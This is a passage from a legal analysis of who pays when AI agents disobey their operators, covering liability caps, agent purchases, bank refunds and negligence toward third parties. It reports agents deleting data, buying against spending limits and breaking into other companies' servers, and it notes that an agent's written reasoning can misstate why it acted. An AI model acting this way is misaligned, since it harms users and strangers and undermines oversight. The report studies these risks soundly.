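A supplier that directs its business at the consumer's country cannot avoid these rules by choosing Californian law. The consumer can also sue in their own country. But the rules protect only people acting outside their trade or profession, so a freelance programmer who uses a Claude Max plan for work generally cannot rely on them, despite having a consumer contract.

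The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives British consumers a remedy especially well suited to cases where an agent deletes their files. If a trader's digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, the trader must repair the damage or pay for it if reasonable care would have prevented it. The remedy covers free software supplied under a contract, but the consumer must prove the lack of care.

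### Businesses in Germany and the UK

German courts also strictly review standard terms between businesses. Section 307 of the Civil Code invalidates a term that puts the other side at an unreasonable disadvantage. The Federal Court of Justice does not let a supplier use standard terms to escape liability for gross negligence. If the supplier breaches an essential duty through ordinary negligence, it may limit its liability, but it must still cover typical and foreseeable damage. An essential duty is one that makes proper performance of the contract possible and on which the customer regularly relies. The supplier must also prove that it was not at fault.

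Whether an agent's obedience is an essential duty is open to argument. The supplier would say its main duty is to provide access to an imperfect model. The operator would reply that it relies on plain-language instructions to control the agent, and that an agent that ignores a command to stop is of little use. The operator has the better argument about instructions to stop or to ask first, because they make it safe to let the agent work alone. If the court agreed, a cap of twelve months' fees would probably be void, because a few thousand dollars is less than the typical cost of losing a business database. German courts do not narrow an excessive clause to what the law allows, so the supplier would face the ordinary statutory rules, which have no cap and include lost profit.

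A supplier can avoid these protections by choosing another country's law, which EU rules let businesses do in a cross-border contract. A German company that buys an agent from a local reseller under German law may therefore have far better rights than a competitor that buys the same agent directly from an American company.

In Britain, too, most disputes between contracting parties over AI agents will depend on their contract. In a July 2026 statement on AI liability, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, concluded that English law could largely manage without a special AI regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Taskforce expected contract to be the main way of allocating the risk, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

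Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier that uses its own standard terms must show that its liability cap is reasonable. Courts consider the parties' bargaining power, the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a software error cost a local council about £1.3 million, and the courts rejected ICL's £100,000 cap, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's cap equal to the contract price, about £105,000, against a claim for £5.5 million between two experienced companies that had negotiated the contract.

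A small firm that accepted a $2,400 liability cap by clicking through standard terms seems closer to the council's position than to that of Watford Electronics. The supplier would argue that the firm paid only $200 a month and could have kept its own backups. As in Germany, choosing foreign law will usually take the cap outside the Act. The Act's main controls also do not apply if English law governs only because the parties chose it.

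### Businesses in the United States

American courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses. A court can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, which usually requires both an unfair bargaining process and a harsh result. Standard terms that nobody can negotiate help show that the process was unfair, but judges expect businesses to protect their own interests. The Uniform Commercial Code (Nebraska Legislature, *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-719*) presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses. The lawyers IMDA consulted in Singapore warned that a market left to itself may put most of the risk on the parties with the least bargaining power, and American contract law does little to prevent this.

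The same section of the Code helps a buyer whose only permitted remedy "fails of its essential purpose". The standard example is a seller that promises only to repair a machine and then cannot do so. An operator could use the rule if its contract offered only to correct the service and the supplier could not make the agent obey. A cap on money is harder to challenge this way, since the supplier can always pay $2,400. Even if the remedy fails, courts disagree about whether a separate exclusion of lost profits still applies, according to FindLaw.

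An operator's most promising route is to prove that the other party's conduct was much worse than ordinary carelessness. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code prevents parties from contracting out of liability for fraud, wilful injury or violations of law. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (Liu, 2025), a sauce company sought $6 million from its manufacturer, which it accused of planning to copy its barbecue sauce and sell it directly to the retailer Trader Joe's. Their contract excluded lost profits. In April 2025, a unanimous California Supreme Court held that the ban on full releases for wilful injury also covers clauses that only limit damages, even when two businesses bargained over them.

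An agent's disobedience will seldom count as wilful injury, because the injury would have to be the supplier's wilful act. An agent's "confession" is not evidence that anyone at Anysphere or Anthropic meant to delete a database. Liu also made clear that section 1668 does not apply to a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. The operator needs a claim for a separate wrong, such as negligence or fraud, and California's economic loss rule blocks that claim unless the harm goes beyond the broken promise.

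Gross negligence is a more realistic claim. In California it means a lack of even slight care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. The state's Supreme Court held in 2007 that agreements to excuse it are generally unenforceable, and the 2025 ruling suggests that courts should treat a low cap the same way. The cap in Anthropic's business terms has no exception for gross negligence, but a California court could refuse to enforce it under this rule. Anysphere's business customers must sue in Texas, where appeal courts have disagreed about whether a contract can excuse gross negligence.

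A week after the sauce case, the California court decided a claim by an injured cyclist against the city of Oakland. The law firm Horvitz & Levy reports that the court limited "violation of law" in section 1668 to specific duties, such as those in statutes, and excluded general duties developed by judges. An operator that could show a breach of a statutory duty, perhaps one on data security, might therefore avoid a release without proving gross negligence.

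The closest guide to how gross negligence might work against a software supplier is Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike, which concerns an ordinary program. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world, and Delta cancelled 7,000 flights. A Georgia judge allowed most of the lawsuit to proceed in May 2025, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta had alleged that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, and the judge considered this enough to plead gross negligence, in a passage quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. The judge rejected Delta's claim that CrowdStrike had misled it before they signed their 2022 agreement, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against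 CrowdStrike*.

The court assessed only Delta's allegations, and CrowdStrike still argued that the contract capped the damages. Gross negligence would also be harder to prove against an agent's supplier. A single test would have revealed the CrowdStrike error, but an agent may obey an instruction thousands of times before disobeying it. A supplier that tested extensively and released an agent with a low failure rate has probably taken at least slight care.

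### The $300,000 loss in three countries

The two businesses have the same subscription and losses as in the earlier example, where repairs made up $50,000 of the $300,000. For the French consumer, suppose instead that the agent deleted the only copy of the key to a digital wallet holding $300,000, which was in a folder the consumer had told it to leave alone.

| Claimant | Likely result | Best realistic result | What decides the difference |
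|---|---|---|---|
| US start-up | $0 to $2,400 | $50,000 to $300,000 | Proof of gross negligence, and the wording of the contract |
| German company | $0 to $2,400 if foreign law governs | $300,000, less a share for its own fault | Whether German law governs, and whether obedience is an essential duty |
| French consumer | Part of the subscription price, and possibly damages | $300,000, less a share for the consumer's own fault | Whether the supplier could have foreseen the loss |

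A start-up with some evidence of gross negligence may still decide not to sue. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so if a case costs $100,000, suing for the full $300,000 makes financial sense only if the chance of winning is above one in three. With a one in ten chance, the claim is worth $30,000 on average.

The German company's result depends mostly on a governing-law clause that it probably never read. If German law applies, the supplier's best defence is that the company should have kept backups. A court that put a third of the blame on the company would award it $200,000.

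The cap does not bind the French consumer. But French contract law normally limits damages to losses that were foreseeable when the parties made the contract, unless the supplier's fault was gross or deliberate. The supplier of a general assistant could foresee lost files, but might persuade a court that it could not foresee a fortune stored in one of them. The consumer could also bring a product liability claim, which the supplier cannot exclude by contract.

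### No ruling yet on a disobedient agent

As of early December 2026, there was no known court ruling or public settlement on an operator's contract claim over a disobedient agent. Solicitors Journal, which reviewed common-law decisions that year, found no case that directly addressed the question. No lawsuit over the PocketOS deletion has become public, and PocketOS has a smaller loss to claim because its data was recovered.

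The lawsuits that have reached court were brought by plaintiffs who are not parties to the contract. An advocacy group sued OpenAI in September 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's attorney general also sued in November, over an alleged attack by 700 agents (PYMNTS, *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill*, 2026). OpenAI was running those agents itself, so neither case will test the liability cap in a customer's contract.

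Operators may still recover something despite the lack of rulings. Suppliers can settle complaints with a refund, as Replit offered to do with Lemkin, and Anthropic's terms send business disputes to private arbitration. An arbitrator's decision may never become public and does not bind the next arbitrator, so operators could bring such claims for years without learning whether a court would enforce a supplier's liability cap.

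## Contracts and payments an agent makes against instructions

An operator that tells its agent to ask before buying anything will usually still have to pay if the agent buys without asking. The seller saw an ordinary order and could not have known about the instruction, and the law protects sellers who reasonably rely on what they see. The operator's bank will often refuse a refund, because the operator gave the agent the means to pay. EU consumers are better off, mainly because they can return most goods they buy online.

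### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law sets out when one person, the agent, can commit another, the principal, to a contract. According to the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a principal can give actual authority through explicit instructions or by repeatedly letting the agent do the same kind of task. An operator that tells its AI agent "Do not buy without asking" withholds authority to buy without approval. But if the operator has let the agent place twenty orders without asking, it may have given the agent some authority to do so.

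An agent without actual authority still binds its principal to a purchase if it had apparent authority, meaning that something the principal said or did led the seller to reasonably believe the agent was authorized. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that an employee may order new products. If the manager later forbids the employee to order but doesn't tell the distributor, the bar must still pay for the employee's next order.

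An operator does much the same when it connects its agent to an account with a regular supplier and pays the first few invoices. A private spending limit then gives the operator no defence against that supplier. The operator has a better argument against a seller it has never dealt with, because it told that seller nothing about the agent. But the seller probably received a valid card and a delivery address, and assumed the customer was placing the order. Courts generally decide whether two parties agreed by how their conduct appeared from outside.

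An operator can also lose its defence after the purchase if it knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act, because the law may then treat the act as authorised. Lawyers call this ratification. An operator that wants to dispute an order should therefore object quickly and leave the goods unused.

These rules developed for human agents. Frankfurt Kurnit considers it unsettled in the United States when an AI agent's purchase binds a consumer.

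### Why software is not a legal agent

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, only a person can be an agent, and a person must be able to hold rights and owe duties. The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool. In one of its examples, an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a shop where the owner has a tab. The dog is not an agent either, but the owner still owes the shop for the beer.

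*Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, in the Duke Law & Technology Review, argues that modern systems have far more autonomy than a dog and that the law should recognize them as persons. Failing that, a founder could set up a company, write into its rules that it will do whatever the software decides, and then withdraw. Some American states' company laws may allow this. A seller would gain little from this arrangement, because the company might own nothing.

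A human agent who exceeds their authority may owe damages to the seller, for claiming a power they did not have, and to the principal, for ignoring instructions. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot owe damages to either. The loss therefore falls on the operator or the seller, unless one of them can recover it from another company.

The agent provider is a company, so it can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims on the theory that Workday, which supplied software for screening applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. A provider that undertook to shop for its users might similarly owe them an agent's duty to follow their instructions. Terms that make the user responsible for everything the software does would be an obstacle to that argument.

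Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to software, because software does not respond to incentives and penalties as a human agent does. They would instead use agency law to list the harms to prevent, and prevent them partly through the interfaces that connect agents to other systems. For example, a payment interface can reject any order above $200, whatever the agent tries to do. This is more dependable than a right to sue afterwards, provided somebody sets the limit in the interface and not only in the agent's instructions.

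### Electronic agents in American statutes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, avoids the question of whether software is a legal person by treating the software as its user's tool. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent". Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, part of that state's version of the Act, allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing.

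The Act attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments count acts of the person's software as the person's own. Their example is a computer that orders stock when supplies fall to a set level. The comments add that, as a general rule, whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results.

The drafters had in mind software that stays within its programming, but they foresaw that programs might one day devise their own instructions and left courts to adapt the definition. An operator could argue that a purchase it had forbidden was not its act. A seller could argue, more simply, that the operator chose the tool and switched it on.

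New York relies on the federal E-SIGN Act, which also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not explain when an action is legally attributable to that person.

The Uniform Act lets people undo some mistakes. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's automated website can cancel if the site gave them no chance to correct the error. They must also report it promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. According to the Act's comments, the rule covers only errors made by a human. A shopper whose agent orders 1,000 instead of 100 must rely on the general law of mistake, which is harder to use.

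### The UN model law

In July 2024 the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation that has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and that person cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

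In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that Article 7 attributes an action to a person but does not settle who is liable for it. The article also leaves in place agency law and any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system.

Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the seller cannot rely on the agent's action if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the operator did not expect it. This might cover an order for 40,000 chairs from a firm with six employees, but it would not cover an order for one expensive chair at its advertised price, because nothing about that order would alert the seller.

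The first condition may become harder to meet as agents' failures become better known. Some lawyers in the IMDA group suggested that, since people know agents behave unpredictably, anyone who uses one might be taken to have foreseen and accepted that risk. On that view, an operator could hardly claim that disobedience was unexpected. The condition could also be read more narrowly, so that it depends on whether the operator could have expected this particular kind of purchase. This reading fits the guide better because the guide refers to the circumstances of the action itself.

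The parties can also agree to override Article 8, so a seller could exclude it in its terms. Large buyers can negotiate terms that protect them too. A company that reviews its agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel them within a week, as the IMDA group suggested. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard clauses for automated deals between businesses, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version. A consumer buying from an online shop has no chance to negotiate over the seller's exclusion of Article 8 or to add a right to cancel.

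### Trades at 250 times the market price

The best-known ruling on a contract that software accidentally made is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), from the Singapore Court of Appeal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The same program placed most of the orders that kept Quoine's market working, so few orders were left.

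The exchange's software then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was a fallback that B2C2's programmer had set at 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth around 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

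Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on that claim. Quoine had argued that the trades were invalid because of a unilateral mistake, which requires one party to be mistaken and the other to know it, or in some cases to have had reason to know and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority examined what the programmer had known from the time he wrote the software until the contracts were formed. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the fallback price, and had set out to exploit that mistake. He had not; he had included the price so that the software would always have a figure to work from.

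The majority also held that the two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not enough because it was not a mistake about the terms.

Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2's programmer evidently saw this, since he emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

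### When no programmer foresaw the act

B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority relied on this because it made the programmer's intentions a sensible guide to what the software did. A language model can make choices that neither its developer nor its operator ever considered. The IMDA group left open whether the ruling applies to such systems. It worried that the majority's test might let companies disown any unexpected act by their agents, and that Mance's test would make it harder to know which contracts were safe.

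This difficulty may matter less in an ordinary purchase. The law of mistake concerns what the other party knew, and when an agent makes an unwanted purchase, that party is the seller. A normal online shop with fixed prices uses deterministic software, which its programmer did not design to exploit disobedient agents. The operator mistakenly assumed that its agent would obey, much as the customers assumed that the exchange would work. Under the majority's approach, the operator would probably have to pay, however unpredictable its agent was.

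A sale between two language-model agents is harder to resolve when the seller's agent accepts an absurd order and no human sees it, because there may be no programmer whose knowledge is relevant. Under the majority's reasoning, a court could still take into account the knowledge of a person at the seller who notices the mistake before the contract is formed and lets the system carry on to profit from it. Otherwise Mance's test is easier to apply, because it requires no evidence of what anyone was thinking. It would help an operator whose agent paid 250 times the market price, but not one whose agent paid the normal price for something it had been told not to buy.

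### A company held to its chatbot's words

Sometimes the operator is a seller whose agent tells a customer something it should not. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page of the website, the airline did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

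Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, which was "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for the whole site. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not find a contract at the lower fare, so the decision does not establish that a chatbot's promises bind the company that uses it, though it is often cited as proof of that. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have a better defence. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. Courts elsewhere may take a different approach,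 as one in Hangzhou did when it refused to treat a chatbot's offer of compensation as a promise by its provider.

### Refunds for unauthorised payments in the United States

Even if the purchase is binding, the operator may seek a refund from its bank. American banks must refund consumers for most unauthorised payments, but the definition of "unauthorised" differs between debit and credit cards.

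The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and transfers from consumers' accounts. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning that it is missing pays at most $50, and the bank bears the rest. But a payment does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the card or access code, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person may no longer make payments. The official commentary on the rules applies this exclusion even when the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

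That exclusion closely fits a disobedient agent. Even if software is not a person to whom a consumer can give a card, the payment looks like either the consumer's own or one made by the agent's provider, which is a legal person and received the card details from the consumer, so the consumer still seems to lose. The consumer's claim would be much stronger if a criminal had stolen the card details from the agent, because the consumer would not have given them to the thief.

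The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 and makes the card issuer prove that the use was authorised. A use is authorised if the user had actual or apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held that the company had to pay because giving him the card had led fuel sellers to believe he could use it. An operator that saves its card in an agent's settings is in a similar position.

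Business bank accounts have less protection than consumer accounts. If a bank transfer passed a commercially reasonable security check that the company had agreed to, and the bank acted in good faith, the company normally bears the loss. The company can avoid the loss by showing that whoever sent the order got access from a source outside the company's control, but it cannot show this if it connected the agent to the account itself.

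### Refunds in the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. Otherwise, the bank must refund it by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the payer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. A record showing that someone used the card correctly does not necessarily prove consent.

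Whether a payment was authorised may depend on the agreed form of consent. Banks generally have to check an online payment with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and link the check to the amount and the seller. A consumer who approves a €2,000 payment on their phone has authorised it, even if they thought the agent was buying something cheaper. If the agent paid without that step, the consumer can argue that they never consented. The bank might answer that the consumer gave the agent standing permission when setting it up.

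European consumers must also take reasonable steps to protect their passwords and codes. A consumer who deliberately or very carelessly fails to do so bears the whole loss from an unauthorised payment, and giving an agent a banking password may well count as such a failure. But if the bank did not require the two-factor check, the consumer pays nothing unless they acted fraudulently. Sharing credentials therefore weakens a European consumer's claim but does not automatically end it, whereas it usually ends a claim involving an American debit card.

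A consumer can avoid the risk by using an agent that pays through a licensed payment initiation service, which the consumer has a right to use under the directive. If such a payment is unauthorised, the bank still refunds the consumer and can recover the money from the service if the service was at fault.

### Card networks and agent-payment schemes

Payment companies have built systems that let an agent pay with a digital token, without seeing the full card number. Visa and Mastercard announced theirs in April 2025, and Visa's lets the cardholder set spending limits. Stripe and OpenAI followed in September 2025 with a token that works for only one seller and up to a maximum amount.

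Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from September 2025, records the user's instructions in a digitally signed "mandate", which can include a price limit. The mandate could also affect whether the contract binds the operator. A seller that has received a mandate with a $200 limit cannot reasonably believe the agent has authority to spend $2,000, so the operator could argue that the agent lacked apparent authority.

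None of this technology by itself determines who pays when an agent stays within the limit but ignores an instruction to ask first. Visa's and Mastercard's zero-liability promises cover unauthorised transactions, so whether they apply depends on whether the cardholder authorised the agent. The networks' other grounds for reversing a payment mostly concern sellers that fail to deliver or send the wrong goods, and here the seller did what it promised. The network rules and the bank's terms in force on the day of the purchase would govern any dispute.

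### A $2,000 purchase against a $200 limit

Suppose an operator tells its agent to find an office chair, spend no more than $200 and ask before paying. The agent buys a $2,000 chair at its advertised price from an honest online shop, using payment details the operator gave it. The shop doesn't know about the limit. If the shop refuses a return, the operator can resell the chair for $1,400.

| Buyer and payment method | Contract with the seller | Refund from the bank | Likely loss |
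|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer, debit card | Probably binding | No, because the consumer gave the agent the card | $600 |
| US consumer, credit card | Probably binding | Unlikely if the agent had apparent authority | $600 |
| US company, bank transfer | Probably binding | No, if the transfer passed the agreed security check | $600 |
| EU consumer, card | Consumer can withdraw within 14 days of delivery | Depends on consent, but the consumer may not need it | Return postage |
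| Any buyer, token limited to $200 | No sale, because the payment fails | Nothing to refund | $0 |

EU consumers are best protected because they can withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. This right isn't specific to AI, and it doesn't cover made-to-order goods or hotel rooms for fixed dates. American consumers have no general equivalent and depend on the shop's returns policy.

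The seller would have to return the $2,000 and take back the chair only if the operator can show that the seller knew, or should have known, about the limit. A bank that has refunded a customer can often recover the money from the seller through the card network, but it usually bears the loss itself if the buyer's identity was checked with the network's own security system.

The operator's remaining option is to recover the money from the agent provider. The operator would first have to point to a broken promise, such as a documented spending limit that failed to work. The $2,400 liability cap on a $200-a-month business plan would then allow recovery of the whole $600, but a $20-a-month plan capped at twelve months' fees would allow only $240.

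## Harm to third parties and the duty to take care

People who never chose to use an agent have not accepted its supplier's liability cap, so if it harms them they can in principle recover their whole loss. But they usually must sue in negligence and prove that a person or company was careless. An agent can break a sensible rule even when everyone involved took reasonable care, and the victim then gets nothing. The claim is much stronger if a company saw its agents escaping their limits and carried on. By its own account, OpenAI did this before its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

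### No vicarious liability for software

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay when an employee wrongs a stranger in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee carefully. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in its July 2026 statement that vicarious liability does not cover an AI tool, because a tool is not a person. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, an employer could still be vicariously liable for what an employee does when using AI.

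The gap matters when a business replaces staff with agents. If a booking clerk breaks into another company's computer to get a customer a place, the clerk has committed a wrong, and the employer may have to pay if the break-in was closely connected to the job. If an agent does it, the victim has to find a careless human decision that led to the break-in. The Taskforce suggested looking at decisions about design, testing and deployment when a chatbot makes false statements, and the same approach suits cases where an agent disobeys its operator. If nobody was careless, the victim generally bears the loss.

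The statement does not bind courts, but an English judge relied on an earlier Taskforce statement when he accepted that cryptocurrency is property.

### Whether anyone owed the victim a duty

The lawyers IMDA consulted in Singapore tested negligence law on their invented case of Alice, whose assistant broke into a cloud provider's servers to book her a class. Company Y built the assistant and warned users that it might take unexpected actions and that they remained responsible for those actions. Each time Alice gave the assistant a new task, she repeated her instruction to ask first. The cloud provider, Z, had industry-standard security. Z and the people whose data leaked now want compensation.

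Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a similar alleged case in Australia, in which a user asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user may not have set any limit for the agent to disobey, and few people would sue over a place in a class.

In Singapore, whether a defendant owes a duty of care depends on whether harm was foreseeable, whether the two sides were close enough (proximity), and whether there are policy reasons against a duty. The IMDA group generally agreed that carelessness by any company in the chain could foreseeably damage Z. Proximity was a harder question, because if Company Y owed a duty to Z, with which it had no dealings, it might owe one to the whole world.

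Z could answer that agent companies intend their products to be used at scale, and that people already expect these companies to fix security flaws. Some members also argued that the more control a company has over an agent, the closer it is to the agent's potential victims. This argument is stronger for Z than for the people whose data leaked, because Alice had linked her assistant to a document that Z hosted, and Company Y could expect its product to connect to such services.

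A claim can also fail because the loss is purely financial. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost customers after a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles for months. The California Supreme Court held that the gas company had no duty to protect those businesses from purely financial loss. A rental firm that lost a Saturday's income in the PocketOS outage would face the same rule if it sued Anthropic in California. PocketOS might avoid the rule if the court treated its deleted data as damaged property. Singapore's courts are more open to claims for purely financial loss because they apply the same test of duty to every kind of loss.

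### What reasonable care requires

To judge whether anyone had breached a duty, the IMDA group first considered what each party controlled, then listed precautions that might have been reasonable in Alice's case.

| Party | Possible precautions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, add guardrails against illegal acts, disclose known weaknesses | It cannot anticipate every use |
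| Toolmaker | Block websites known to be harmful | Its browser tool worked as intended |
| Company Y | Test the agent's obedience, let users approve actions, disclose remaining risks | Nobody has defined how much testing is enough |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, monitor its work | Constant monitoring is a heavy burden |
| Cloud provider Z | Maintain standard security, possibly screen out agents | It may not have expected agents at all |
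| People whose data leaked | None | They controlled only where they stored their documents |

Alice has the best defence. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and she had given the agent a clear instruction with examples. If a court expected her to watch the agent until midnight, she would have to do most of the work she had bought it to do. A professional might have to do more. The Taskforce thought professionals could be negligent if they failed to check AI output, and even if they failed to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

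Some members of the group, which included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, thought a model developer should test only for general risks, while others wanted it to build in strong safeguards as well. Following instructions is a general property that nearly every customer needs, so even under the narrower view, a developer would probably have to test for it.

Company Y's warning to Alice does little to show that Y took care towards Z. Z never saw the warning, so it could protect Z only if it led someone else, such as Alice, to take a precaution. The group thought a disclaimer might still affect whether a duty exists.

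A claimant's best approach is to identify a specific precaution that the defendant left out. American courts sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the loss it would probably prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose each year one user in 100,000 has an agent that causes a $500,000 loss, an average of $5 per user. If a confirmation step costs $1 per user and prevents four-fifths of those losses, it saves $4 per user, and leaving it out is careless. If agents usually get around the step, so that it prevents only a tenth of the losses, it saves 50 cents per user, and a reasonable company could leave it out.

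The better a disobedient agent is at evading safeguards, the harder it is for a claimant to show that any one missing safeguard would have been worth its cost. The claimant would then have to argue that nobody should have released the agent with so much access.

### Proving what caused the agent to disobey

Z must also show that it would not have suffered the loss if the defendant had taken care. The model's training, Company Y's design and Alice's wording may together have caused the break-in. Some members of the IMDA group thought a claimant would find it nearly impossible to pinpoint the fault, because nobody can say how much training data would have been enough or how varied it should have been. Others replied that courts already handle complicated evidence and divide blame between several defendants.

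In the Singapore case, the agent recorded before acting that the break-in was a high-impact action on which it would normally consult Alice. It went ahead because she was asleep and the class might soon be full. If that account is accurate, it helps Alice, since a better-worded instruction would have made no difference. It also helps Z, because it suggests that the fault lay in the model or in Company Y's design.

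An agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted, because it is not a direct record of the calculations that produced the action. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints about the answers and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A court that relied on an agent's written reasoning could easily miss the real cause of its action.

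Some evidence supports relying on these records. The evaluation group METR found that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. Breaking into a server takes many steps, so the record may describe the break-in fairly well. But not waking Alice was a single simple choice, which a model could make without writing down its real reason. The record is therefore probably better evidence of how the agent got in than of why it disobeyed.

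Repeating the task would give the court better evidence. Engineers could run the same agent 100 times without the safeguard that Company Y left out, and 100 times with it. If the agent broke into a copy of Z's system in 30 runs without the safeguard and three runs with it, the safeguard would have prevented about nine in ten break-ins. That is well above the civil standard of proof, which requires a claimant to show only that something is more likely than not. To run this test, Z would need access to the model and the original session, both of which the defendants control.

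Courts can also infer carelessness from the event itself. Anat Lior, an assistant law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably find fault without examining the underlying data. A victim could argue the same about an agent that ignores an instruction to ask first. But courts usually draw this inference only when such accidents seldom happen without carelessness. If even well-tested agents sometimes disobey, as the IMDA group believed, the defendant has a good argument that disobedience alone does not show carelessness.

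### Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm

A defendant pays only for types of harm that it could reasonably have foreseen, but it need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. The workers' employer was liable because they could have foreseen that a child might get burned, even though they could not have foreseen the explosion.

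This distinction helps the victims of disobedient agents. The group gave the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company might not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money. On this reasoning, the surprising way an agent disobeyed would not excuse the defendant.

Alice's case is harder because the result depends on how broadly the court defines the type of harm. "Disruption to an online service that the agent was using" seems foreseeable, but the group saw a strong argument that hacking was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation for a personal assistant. The known unpredictability of agents does not help Z much because, as the group recognised, Z must still name a type of harm that someone should have expected.

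The claimants' case has grown stronger since the group finished its discussions in May 2026. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A developer would now struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent hacking a server. Company Y might still argue that OpenAI's and Meta's incidents happened during testing and revealed little about a finished consumer product. The Taskforce thought a developer or deployer could be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable, so each new public incident makes liability more likely.

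### When everyone took care

The IMDA group accepted that the break-in in Alice's case could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care. No known guardrail stops a general-purpose agent every time. The developer might have trained the model to obey, Company Y might have tested it thoroughly, and Alice had told it to ask. In that case, negligence law would leave Z to pay for its own downtime, and the identity-theft victims would have to pursue the thieves.

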